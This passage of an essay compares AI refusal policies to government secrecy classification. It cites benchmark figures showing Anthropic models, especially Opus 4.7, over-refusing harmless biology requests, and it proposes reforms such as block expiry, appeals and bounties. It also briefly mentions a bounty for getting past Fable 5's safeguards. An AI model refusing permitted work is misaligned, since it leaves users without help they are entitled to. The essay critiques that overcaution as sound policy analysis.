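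The evidence in biology is less clear. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone making a biological weapon capabilities they "could not find anywhere else." Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly improve novices' overall success at laboratory work related to virology. But many people in both groups failed to finish, and models have improved a lot since then.

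The danger of a more capable model explains the Fable 5 blocks fairly well. Anthropic let a weaker model answer the same questions, which it would not have done if it feared only the topic. But danger doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic judged the biological abilities of the two models effectively the same. Yet in RefusalBench, Opus 4.7 refused 77 percent of requests about harmless human proteins, up from 33 percent for Opus 4.6. Both versions refused every request in the most dangerous group, so the increase blocked no additional requests there.

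The next version, Opus 4.8, was probably at least as capable in biology as Opus 4.7, but it seems to have refused fewer of BioTIER's harmless prompts. That suggests Opus 4.7's extra refusals were a mistake that the company later reduced, not a response to new dangers.

Strict refusals also do less good when another model will answer. The most permissive model in BioTIER answered 95 percent of the risky prompts. That weakens the case for refusing questions that any decent model can answer, but not the case for refusing questions that only the most capable models can answer well.

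### Which reforms carry over?

AI developers could adapt automatic declassification by giving every broad block an end date, when it would lapse unless the developer showed with fresh tests that it was still needed. Anthropic has promised to narrow its safeguards and has partly done so, but it doesn't appear to have set a date on which any block ends by default. Expiry would need more care here than with old documents, because a secret has usually become less dangerous after 25 years, while an AI system's answers may be getting more dangerous.

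Outside benchmarks provide a partial check on AI refusals, as the appeals panel, ISCAP, does on classification decisions. Marshall and colleagues run a public tracker that counts both refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones, so a developer can't score well by refusing everything or by answering everything. But a benchmark can't be used to overturn a developer's decision, and a user whose harmless request is refused usually has nobody to appeal to. Developers could let users contest refusals and have someone review a random sample of the complaints.

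Reducing the number of people who can classify information has no useful counterpart in AI refusal, because one classifier already decides for millions of users. Its written rules are therefore as important as a classification guide, and much easier to fix. Anthropic's August improvement came largely from rewriting those rules, with advice from outside experts, and retraining the classifier on them.

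Lauren Harper's proposal to pay employees who successfully challenge a classification would also be easy to copy. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bounty program for people who could get past its safeguards. The company could also pay for examples of harmless requests that the safeguards block, with larger rewards for finding a bad rule than a single bad refusal.
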